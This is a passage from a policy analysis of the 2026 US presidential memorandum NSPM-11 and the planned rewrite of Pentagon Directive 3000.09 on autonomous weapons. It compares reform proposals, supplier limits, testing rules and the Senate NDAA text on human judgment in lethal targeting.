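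Commanders decide whether to use the time saved to check targets or to attack more of them, and how much error to accept. Israel's Lavender system, which helped generate targets in Gaza, is a disputed example. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong. They attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

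None of these figures shows what share of recommended targets were wrong, or how many of the errors people caught. Both matter more as the pace increases. If software were wrong about 1% of its targets and a force considered 1,000 a day, its staff would have to find ten errors a day among 990 correct recommendations. Hawley found that people do this kind of monitoring badly.

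## June 2026: what NSPM-11 orders

Trump's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 mentions none of these accidents or experiments. Only one sentence of the White House memorandum, section 3(a), is about autonomous weapons. The rest covers AI in general, but section 3(a) ties the directive to the policy in section 2, so parts of that policy matter for weapons too.

### The order to update the directive

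Section 3(a) gives Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue the update and requires a yearly review after that. His deputy could probably sign the update, as Hicks did in 2023, because section 3(a) doesn't include the "without designee" restriction that the memorandum places on agency heads when they report contract waivers.

The memorandum does not define "update," so either a few amendments or an entirely new directive would comply. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven and its Joint AI Center, called the three-month deadline tight but achievable for modest changes, and thought a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly in that time. The Pentagon's rulebook normally allows more time than Trump did, even for a small change.

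One stated purpose is to account for "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems." Shanahan agreed that the directive could use an update on this point, since the Pentagon wrote the 2023 text shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Another stated purpose is to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and the AI respects "the chain of command and operational authorities." The sentence also calls for consistency with section 2.

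Read strictly, these purposes apply only to the yearly review, which would leave the first update in September with no stated goals. That is probably loose drafting. Section 3(e) separately requires the Pentagon to bring all its relevant policies into line with the memorandum.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. This requires people to be in charge, but not to choose each target. If an authorized commander sends a drone to find and destroy enemy tanks, the drone can pick the tanks by itself without breaking the chain of command. The definition may be aimed at suppliers as much as at machines, given Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations.

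Section 3(a) does not require Hegseth to loosen or tighten the senior review, and it does not mention the exemptions or the waiver. It also does not require him to publish the result. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. The word "human" appears once, where Trump accuses America's competitors of using AI and autonomous technology with "little regard for appropriate human oversight."

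Hegseth could therefore keep, strengthen or delete the human-judgment clause and still comply with the order to issue an update. Deleting it would fit poorly with the criticism of competitors, but that criticism is in the introduction and does not bind him. On the day of the signing, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), described the memorandum as acknowledging the need to maintain oversight of autonomous weapons. The text supports this only in general terms, with a promise of "rigorous oversight" as agencies buy and deploy AI.

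### The four pillars

Section 2 sets out four policy "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. They are the closest the memorandum comes to specifying what the new directive should contain, and they do not all support the same changes.

Under the adoption pillar, agencies must accelerate their use of AI, partly by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." The senior review, with its two rounds of approval, is an obvious candidate for elimination. But the memorandum does not specify which barriers are unnecessary, so officials could keep the review if they think it prevents accidents, or abolish it if they think it only repeats ordinary testing. The pillar also calls for "rapid experimentation," which would need no change to the rules, since the 2023 text already lets the services experiment without senior approval.

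On 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) quoted the phrase about barriers in a letter to Hegseth. He feared that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews would lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He also argued that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace in an allied country after an accident there, so an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. This is a harder problem than ordinary jamming or decoys because the enemy would want the weapon to keep working and hit the wrong people. A weapon that performed well against decoys in a desert test might still be vulnerable.

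Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when decision-support systems recommend the targets, and whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June.

Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers where possible, and building or customizing it where security or the mission requires. This could conflict with the 2023 requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain a weapon's technology and data sources, because a company may not want to reveal how it trained its model. Officials could respond by loosening the requirement or choosing a model that their own engineers can inspect.

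Under the same pillar, agencies should share AI across "multiple missions where possible," but also choose technology "optimized for their intended use." For a weapon, the second instruction is much closer to the 2023 text, which requires another senior review if an approved weapon's missions or targets change substantially. An image-recognition program that works well on reconnaissance photographs may be unsafe in a drone that uses it to select and attack targets.

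The assurance pillar is the best argument that defenders of the existing safeguards have. It requires all the AI that agencies adopt to be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," to operate in accordance with law and policy, and to go through rigorous testing, with no exemption for urgent need. A Secretary who cut the testing of autonomous weapons would have trouble reconciling the cut with this pillar.

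The accountability pillar forbids agencies to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it requires them to respect civil liberties and privacy. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting "these obligations." A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes a chain of command running from the American people through the President to the warfighter. But the pillar does not make anyone accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. That responsibility comes from the law of war and the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

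The pillar's ban on "ideological bias" also differs from the directive's principle that the department should minimize unintended bias. A drone's software might mistake farmers for fighters more often in one region because it was trained on too few pictures of local clothing. That bias would be dangerous but not ideological. A rewrite of the directive that copied the memorandum's wording could remove the protection against such bias.

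### What "steerable" and "controllable" mean

The memorandum defines each of the four qualities it requires of AI. The 2023 text describes some of the same qualities in different words.

| Quality | Definition in NSPM-11 | Closest provision in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions | Explicit, well-defined uses, with testing throughout the AI's life |
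| Robustness | The ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | The ability to work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt |
| Steerability | The ability to shape how a system behaves internally, so that it pursues chosen objectives | No direct equivalent; testers must confirm that programmers can quickly retrain or correct the software |
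| Controllability | The ability to monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and to take "corrective action as needed" | The ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system |

The memorandum's robustness requirement is arguably stricter than anything in the 2023 directive. The directive requires a weapon to work where the military plans to use it, while the memorandum's definition of robustness also covers conditions outside those plans. A drone designed to find tanks in a desert would need to maintain some level of performance if it strayed over a town. The definition does not specify what level, and a weapon's best performance in an unfamiliar place might be to hold fire.

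Steerability is a newer idea, suited to AI models whose behavior depends more on training than on rules a programmer wrote. A model is steerable if engineers can make it pursue the objectives they choose. Those objectives need not be good. The definition also does not specify how much of an attack decision people should leave to the machine, so a perfectly steerable drone could still select every target by itself.

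How strict the controllability standard is depends on when the monitoring takes place. If someone must be able to monitor and correct a weapon during the attack, the standard would rule out a drone that keeps seeking targets after jamming cuts its radio link. That would be much stricter than the 2023 text, which allows such a drone if it stays within its limits and passes the senior review. But if studying the results afterward and fixing the software before the next mission is enough, almost any weapon would qualify.

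The 2023 text is more precise here because its "governable" principle mentions disengaging or deactivating a system. The memorandum's "corrective action as needed" might not include either. Its definition also doesn't require a person to do the monitoring, so another program could do it. If the Pentagon replaced its older wording with the memorandum's, it could weaken the rule while appearing to follow the assurance pillar.

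Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, assessed the memorandum separately for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. He reads the standard as requiring AI that can be steered to the commander's intent and is "severable the moment it goes wrong." That would be a good rule for weapons, but it goes beyond the text. The definitions do not mention commanders or require anyone to be able to shut a system off at once.

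### Limits on suppliers

The assurance pillar also limits what AI companies can do after a sale. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary is able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The bar applies to companies and adversaries, so it does not stop a soldier from switching off a drone. It would matter more if the maker of a drone's recognition software learned that the software sometimes mistakes ambulances for army trucks. The company could warn the Pentagon and offer a correction, but it could not ground the drones or change the software on its own authority. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a supplier could not withdraw a deployed model even over safety concerns.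 A military reason for the rule is that a company that can switch off a weapon remotely could be hacked or pressured into doing so during a battle.

Under section 3(b), the Pentagon and other agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. They can terminate for default, if the supplier failed to do what it promised, or for convenience, which requires no such failure. The order also covers subcontractors, so a drone manufacturer might have to replace the company that supplies its software.

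Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense noted that an exception could cover Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model in use at the NSA.

Many readers think these clauses require companies to accept any lawful use of their AI. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client advisory from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the termination order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That may well be the intention. Shanahan said there was "absolutely no question" that the language came from the Anthropic dispute.

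Section 2 forbids companies to have the *capability* to prevent use, but it does not explicitly forbid them to set limits on use. Officials could argue that a contract banning a model from autonomous weapons gives the supplier a legal capability to prevent that use. A company that only asked for such a ban, and turned down the contract when the Pentagon refused, would not have that capability.

How broadly the policy applies will depend on the contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that she was waiting to see what the policy "looks like in a clause." If officials apply it broadly, suppliers will have little say over how the military uses their AI in weapons, and the limits on those weapons will have to come from the law and Directive 3000.09. That would make the content of the directive's rewrite more important.

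### The testing methods and the classified annex

The memorandum orders standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days. That deadline fell on 3 October, a month after the deadline for updating the directive on autonomous weapons. Unless the methods were ready early, Hegseth would have to update the directive without them, though they could be added at the first yearly review.

The Secretary must act through the director of the NSA, jointly with the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House reviews the methods before any publication. The 2023 directive gives the main responsibility for weapons-testing standards to other Pentagon offices, including the operational testing office. The memorandum does not explain how the two sets of standards should relate to each other. NSA specialists may be very good at testing whether an enemy can hack a model, but measuring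 how often a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank is a different task. Shanahan supports faster adoption but warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen."

A classified annex was due on 3 September, the same day as the directive. The memorandum does not name the annex's author and describes its contents only as "sensitive national security issues." The annex could contain secret rules on autonomous weapons, but nothing in the memorandum shows that it does. The Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced also had a classified annex.

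### What the repeal removed

President Joe Biden issued that earlier order, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), in October 2024. Its text, in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), called for military AI to operate within a "responsible human chain of command and control." Agencies had to manage risks including automation bias and operators not understanding a system well enough to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." They also had to review their guidance every year and publish it where feasible. Trump kept a yearly review but did not repeat the instruction to publish the guidance.

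Most of the detailed rules were in an accompanying document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). For AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the framework only referred agencies to Directive 3000.09 and any later policy. The repeal therefore left the 2023 rules for those weapons in place.

It did remove rules on software that helps people decide what to attack. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike or identify whether civilians were present without rigorous testing and oversight by trained personnel. It also set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, a category that probably included much of the software that recommends targets. Agencies had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the AI in a realistic context, train its operators and take steps to prevent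 overreliance on it. They also had to arrange an independent evaluation where practicable.

The framework had partly filled a gap in Directive 3000.09, which does not apply to targeting software in a headquarters. Trump revoked NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" immediately but gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems. During that time, agencies could still follow their own rules, and the law of war still applied. The memorandum does not require the new policy to restore the rule on casualty estimates.

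The framework also banned agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy already included the same commitment.

In its fact sheet, the White House defends the repeal by claiming that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and made the military dangerously dependent on single vendors. NSM-25 did burden agencies, which had to write risk assessments and keep inventories of high-impact AI. But Breaking Defense (2024) described the policy at its release as regulating sensitive uses without banning them. Officials could waive some or all of the safeguards, subject to review at least once a year. The minimum practices also did not become mandatory until April 2025, three months after Biden left office, so they can explain little of any earlier delay in AI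 adoption, and even less of any delay in autonomous weapons, which the framework left to the directive.

The claim about single vendors is even weaker, because NSM-25 directed agencies to simplify procurement so that more companies could compete, and to give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems." Agencies may still have relied too much on one supplier, but NSM-25 did not direct them to. According to the fact sheet, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks in May 2026, a month before NSPM-11.

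### First reactions

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), makes nearly the opposite complaint, accusing Trump of paying "lip service" to rights while providing no framework to protect them. This is true of the memorandum itself, which replaces pages of detailed practices with a few general duties. But the memorandum also orders officials to write a governance policy, which EPIC does not mention. EPIC also objects that parts of the text refer to the rights of "American citizens," although the Constitution also protects noncitizens. This wording matters a lot for surveillance but much less for drones over foreign battlefields.

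Horowitz sees "more continuity than change." He helped write the Biden-era policies, so he has no obvious reason to favor their replacement. He is right about the general principles, because both presidents wanted testing, human accountability and faster adoption. The signing also did not change law or policy on autonomous weapons. His description fits targeting software less well, since the repeal removed specific restrictions and left their replacement to officials.

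Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead describes a decisive shift in priority from careful governance to speed. The memorandum's Section 2 does begin with a promise to accelerate AI. Nguyen thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, and its assurance pillar supports that interpretation. Under either interpretation, the memorandum has no rule for what Hegseth should do when a test would take six months and a commander wants the weapon in two.

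Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, gave the favorable response of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that has pressed Congress for stronger AI provisions. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed "updated guidance for autonomous weapons systems to match improving capabilities," along with the plans for testing and technical staff. Nobody outside the government had seen the new text, so he was praising the decision to update the directive. Crowell & Moring was also guessing when it warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. Vice President JD Vance had spoken publicly about the need for safeguards on autonomous weapons a week before the signing, which is one reason to doubt that the administration simply wanted fewer rules.

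Horowitz was more worried about whether officials would keep the memorandum's promises. He argued that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and that this White House had acted as though executive power had no constraints. Still, he considered the update itself common sense. The Pentagon had already announced it, and it offered a chance to make a document written for officials easier for the public to understand.

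## Summer 2026: proposals for the new directive and what they would mean for lethal weapons

NSPM-11 left Hegseth free to change almost anything in the directive. Proposals from outside the Pentagon ranged from clarifying a few definitions to requiring a person to approve every lethal attack. Some came before the memorandum and others after its September deadline, but they concern the same few clauses of the 2023 directive.

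### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes broadening the directive by defining an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The agent could be inside a munition or be software that commands munitions from elsewhere.

A Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Both armies therefore rely on software that combines sensor reports and tracks whose drone is where, and CSIS expects such software eventually to choose targets and order strikes too. If it does, a directive that regulated only the drone would not cover the software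 that chose the target.

The Pentagon would have to change the definition of an autonomous weapon and narrow the exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems. Headquarters software that could pick a target and send a drone to destroy it without human involvement would then need both senior approvals. Reviewers would want evidence about the whole network, such as what the software does when two sensors disagree or a unit connects a new type of drone.

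Maven would stay outside this definition as long as it only recommended targets and people made the decisions. But CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction," which is much broader. That could include a program that summarizes intelligence reports, and three senior officials could not review every such program.

The gap in the 2023 text is also smaller than CSIS suggests. The Department of Defense glossary defines an operator as a person, so if software alone chooses a drone's target, the drone is not semi-autonomous. It already needs the senior review unless an exemption or earlier approval covers it. It is less clear whether the reviewers would have to examine the headquarters software as part of the weapon, and CSIS's wording would settle that.

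Noah Tan, writing for Just Security, also wants the directive to address AI agents. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that plans and carries out multi-step actions and proposes courses of action to commanders. Tan finds it unclear which of the Pentagon's categories such agents belong in.

The hardest case is an AI agent that still needs a person's approval. Suppose it finds 40 vehicles, rules out 30, assigns drones to the other ten and submits the plan to an officer for approval. The officer has selected the targets, so the drones count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. But the officer may have looked at each vehicle for only a few seconds. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).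 CSIS's definition would not solve this problem, because a person still intervenes. The directive would need a rule on what the officer must check before approving.

### When a target group scatters

Tan would otherwise keep the directive's structure and clarify its definitions, starting with the "specific target group" that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. In his example, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to find cover. Tan asks whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

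He thinks this would arguably break the link to the original human judgment, even if the drones stayed in their assigned area. If they then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original strike was responsible.

A clearer definition of a group could make the policy stricter or looser. If a formation stopped being a group once it dispersed, the drones would have to break off or an operator would have to choose again. A swarm that the military intended to keep searching by itself would be autonomous and would normally need the senior review. If the operator's choice instead covered the tanks wherever they went, the same swarm could avoid the review. The looser rule would make sense only if the drones could recognize those particular tanks again, which would be hard to prove in a test.

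The Pentagon could write a precise rule without setting distances, for example by requiring a weapon to break off when it loses track of the group. This would address the best objection to a precise rule, which is that a distance suitable for ships at sea would be far too large for tanks in a town.

Better definitions would not settle every dispute, because some are partly about what a weapon actually did. In Libya, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones reportedly attacked convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strikes.

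### What a commander must decide before launch

Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive in 2023, sees less need for new rules. He told NOTUS that the text was drafted to adapt to new technologies. He was not very worried about an update, because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys.

There is a good case for this view, because the directive mostly regulates what a weapon does and what evidence its developers must produce, so a new kind of AI may need new tests but not new rules. Troops also have an obvious interest in weapons that will not attack them. But the Army still cut Patriot training after 1991, and that interest protects civilians less. Political appointees also hold two of the three votes in each senior review. In his commentary with Nguyen, Horowitz himself questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of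 responsible AI.

He therefore wants Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force. Inside the Pentagon, Horowitz mainly wants better communication. He wants officials to explain that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, and to talk about human responsibility instead of whether a human is "in the loop". None of this would change which weapons need the review or what evidence the review requires. The commander who authorized the mission would remain accountable.

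Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the Army War College, agrees that people exercise most of their control before launch. But Deveraux thinks the directive gives commanders too little help in doing so. The word "appropriate" appears in it nearly two dozen times, and most of the detailed guidance concerns how to develop a weapon, with little on when to use one. Deveraux would add four kinds of rules:

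- **Certification:** operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions.
- **Authority:** a division or joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could launch less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions:** staff would complete a checklist covering the search area, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. The Pentagon could also forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that are easily confused with civilian ones.
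- **Accountability:** units would report and investigate unintended attacks, and a database would share the lessons, as the military already does for aviation accidents.

If a certified staff had planned a lawful attack in this way, Deveraux would consider the human-judgment standard met. These rules would require more evidence from a unit that wants to launch a weapon and make it much clearer who authorized the attack. They would not change which weapons need the senior review.

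The checklist could end up replacing judgment. Hawley found that officials could satisfy the Army's "positive human control" rule with little more than a person at the controls. Similarly, a staff could fill in every line of Deveraux's checklist without knowing that the drone sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks. Certification would help only if the training covered each weapon's known failures, which Patriot's training did not.

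Deveraux would also allow exceptions to the requirement that relevant personnel be able to explain a weapon's technology, because machine learning may make explanations impractical. Audits after each mission could partly replace those explanations. The audits would help engineers correct the software, but they would not prevent harm from the first mistake.

### Would fewer reviews mean faster weapons?

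Horowitz's description of the senior review could be used to argue for abolishing it. If the review only checks rules that every weapon already has to meet, three senior officials are repeating work that others have done. Deveraux calls the existing policy "highly restrictive," and NSPM-11 orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers.

Horowitz replies that the review makes leaders take an extra look at weapons that might "raise eyebrows." He also thinks it can give troops more confidence in a weapon they would otherwise hesitate to use.

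Small Wars Journal predicted a compromise in which the Pentagon would relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk weapons and keep a human in the loop for lethal ones. But the 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop for lethal weapons, and it already exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. To relax the rules, the Pentagon would have to exempt more weapons, perhaps non-lethal ones used against people or lethal ones that officials considered low-risk.

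To abolish the review, the Pentagon would delete the paragraph that requires the two approvals and the section that lists what the officials must verify. Every lethal autonomous weapon would then go through ordinary procurement. Testing and legal review would continue, but the lawyers' main questions are narrower than the officials' checks. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. They can also recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

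A drone that mistook one tractor in 50 for a tank might pass those tests. Someone would still have to decide whether that error rate was acceptable. Without the senior review, the decision would rest mainly with the service that wanted the drone.

Wood and Hamilton want faster reviews but warn against cutting rules to get them, because many rules that look unnecessary were written in response to past accidents. They propose placing advisers inside companies, which could save time if the advisers find a defect before engineers build several more versions on top of it. This would not require changing the 2023 directive, because the advisers would work at each company's discretion and add no oversight.

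Because a company could ignore the advice or choose advisers who rarely gave it bad news, the advisers would be a poor replacement for the senior officials' power to refuse. The officials would still need that power, along with independent evidence.

Human Rights Watch wants more transparency and few waivers, which is nearly the opposite of a shorter review. The Pentagon has not disclosed how long any senior review has taken, so outsiders cannot tell how much time abolishing it would save. It could publish the length of each review without revealing how the weapon works, which would help both sides of the argument.

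### A person for every lethal attack

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should replace the directive's central clause on "appropriate levels of human judgment" with a requirement for "meaningful human control." Horowitz objects that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons allow. The Pentagon would have to define the term carefully to avoid banning ordinary missiles that steer themselves after launch.

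*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes a narrower case for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions in ground combat. In 2009, Ramos commanded a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized the platoon to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

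This is an odd argument for human judgment, since a human made the mistake. Ramos acknowledges that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but would use it only to inform the decision. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks AI is structurally incapable of the judgment needed to tell which it is. A soldier may not be able to tell either, but can sometimes wait or move to get a better view.

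The article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* presents certifying a weapon as an alternative to human control of each attack. It cites a 1994 accident during Operation Provide Comfort, in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq. Investigators found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident. But the article considers autonomous weapons currently unsuitable for highly uncertain attacks, including those on moving and unidentified threats. Ramos reaches a similar conclusion about ground combat.

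Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on error rates. One is that a combatant who kills must be able to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice, a claim Heller (2023) challenges in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Someone who accepts this claim would reject an autonomous weapon even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, but the comparison would matter to someone who rejects the claim.

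The most specific proposal is *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the delay if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The law would make semi-autonomous operation the default, with fully autonomous attacks as exceptions for particular missions.

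ARI wants this because machine learning can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions. Maven's image recognition, for example, was first trained on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it worked poorly in Ukraine until the developers added satellite images of that country. ARI would therefore also require companies to document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before they could win a contract. This requirement would come before the senior review and would apply to semi-autonomous weapons too.

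ARI's five-second minimum is hard to defend. ARI cites research suggesting that people need at least three seconds to understand a situation even minimally, and that understanding improves greatly up to about seven seconds. One of the two studies tested drivers of automated cars. ARI also writes that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot properly assess and override a weapon's recommendation, which would make its own minimum too short.

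ARI accepts that time alone does not guarantee good oversight. A minimum review time would at least stop the military from counting a one-second glance as a decision. It would also slow large attacks, because one person approving attacks by 100 drones one at a time would need more than eight minutes.

Jamming is a bigger problem, because an enemy could stop a drone from attacking by cutting the radio link it needs to ask for approval. ARI calls this the strongest military argument for autonomy, but points out that nobody can stop a mistaken attack once the link is lost. Deveraux thinks even the 2023 text burdens units in these conditions, because it requires a weapon that cannot finish within its limits to stop or get new instructions.

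The Pentagon could instead base the rule on the target and its surroundings. Ramos, Deveraux and Horowitz all consider autonomy easier to justify at sea or in the air than in ground combat. A new clause could allow a drone without a radio link to attack warships but forbid it to attack people or search a town. The 2023 directive leaves such distinctions to the reviewers and commanders.

Requiring approval for every attack would make it easier to identify who approved it, but that person might not deserve most of the blame if, for example, they relied on a warning that engineers knew was often false. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that the law does not yet settle who is responsible when these weapons kill the wrong person. One of its examples is Bullfrog, a system that automatically aims firearms at drones and that the Marine Corps selected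 in July 2026. Automatic aiming alone does not make Bullfrog autonomous under the directive, because a marine might still choose each target.

### The same drone under each proposal

Under the 2023 text, the tank-hunting drone from the earlier example needs both senior approvals.

| Proposal | What would happen to the drone |
|---|---|
| Count software as a weapon (CSIS) | It would still need both approvals, and so would software that sent other drones after the tanks without a person's involvement |
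| Define target groups more precisely (Just Security) | It would still need both approvals, because one model of tank is not a specific group |
| Keep the 2023 rules (Horowitz) | Nothing would change |
| Add rules for commanders (Deveraux) | It would need both approvals, then a certified staff, a completed checklist and an authorized commander for each mission |
| Put advisers in companies (Wood and Hamilton) | It would need both approvals, but its developers might learn of problems sooner |
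| Abolish the senior review | The service could field it after ordinary testing, legal review and procurement approval |
| Require a five-second decision (ARI) | A person would get at least five seconds to decide before each attack, unless a commander waived the rule |
| Require approval in ground combat (Ramos) | It could find the tanks, but a person would have to approve each attack |

### Should rivals set the pace?

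CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," because Russia is already using fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from every attack. But the same paper says nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, although Russia's V2U has come closest. Russia may be learning quickly, but the paper provides only weak evidence that it has a large lead in autonomous weapons.

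Ukraine's success also does not depend on letting machines make the final decision. CSIS attributes much of it to Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers and later expanded to share video and coordinate drones. The Pentagon could copy Delta without changing Directive 3000.09. It could also experiment with autonomy in training exercises, as CSIS advises, since the directive's 2023 text requires no senior approval for experiments.

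CSIS wanted the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body that replaced Replicator, to lead this work. Hegseth has since proposed a larger organization, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). An internal memo later set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

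A single organization could collect test results that the services now keep separately. But it would also be a powerful advocate for fielding the weapons, so it should not be the only judge of their safety. DefenseScoop reported that Gallego asked in June whether the existing group had staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that AI policy can be outdated within six months and must account for what adversaries are doing. That is a good reason to review the policy often and to improve defenses against swarms that attack too fast for people to respond. The 2023 exemptions already allow supervised autonomous weapons for much of that defense.

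The argument is weaker for weapons that search for targets. Even if Russia accepts more mistakes to field such weapons sooner, the United States would still have to obey the law of war. Gallego also told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it "easier for you to go to war." A faster weapon could increase that danger even if it helped the United States win a particular battle.

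## June to December 2026: Congress's attempt to put the rules into law

Hegseth could adopt any of these proposals in a new directive, but a later Secretary could undo that with another. A law would last until Congress changed it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to turn much of the 2023 directive into law, including the human-judgment standard, which the earlier reporting laws had left as policy.

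The committee put the rules in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which it approved by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Most of the rules come from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted this language, along with large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, also Democrats.

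### The Senate text and the 2023 directive

Section 1647 of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a copy of the committee's text, would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "appropriate human oversight." The 2023 directive permits autonomous weapons but does not make their wider use a goal. The Coons-Reed bill had the same goal as Section 1647, but the committee softened its call for "continuous and rigorous" oversight.

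| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Stopping a weapon | Clear procedures for turning its functions on and off | Ways to intervene at every stage, and manual control under jamming, when appropriate for the design |
| Records | Technology and data that relevant staff can audit | Records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions, for review after an attack |
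| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who approves | Three senior officials, who must all agree | One under secretary or another designee, in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| Targeting software | Not covered unless it is part of a weapon | Covers AI that helps validate or acquire lethal targets, or decide to engage them |
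| Accidents and near misses | No central repository | A central repository, with required reporting |
| Urgent need | The Deputy Secretary may waive the senior review | No waiver procedure, but a broad clause on crises and wars |
| Nuclear launch | Left to a separate policy | No AI or autonomy in the decision to launch or detonate |

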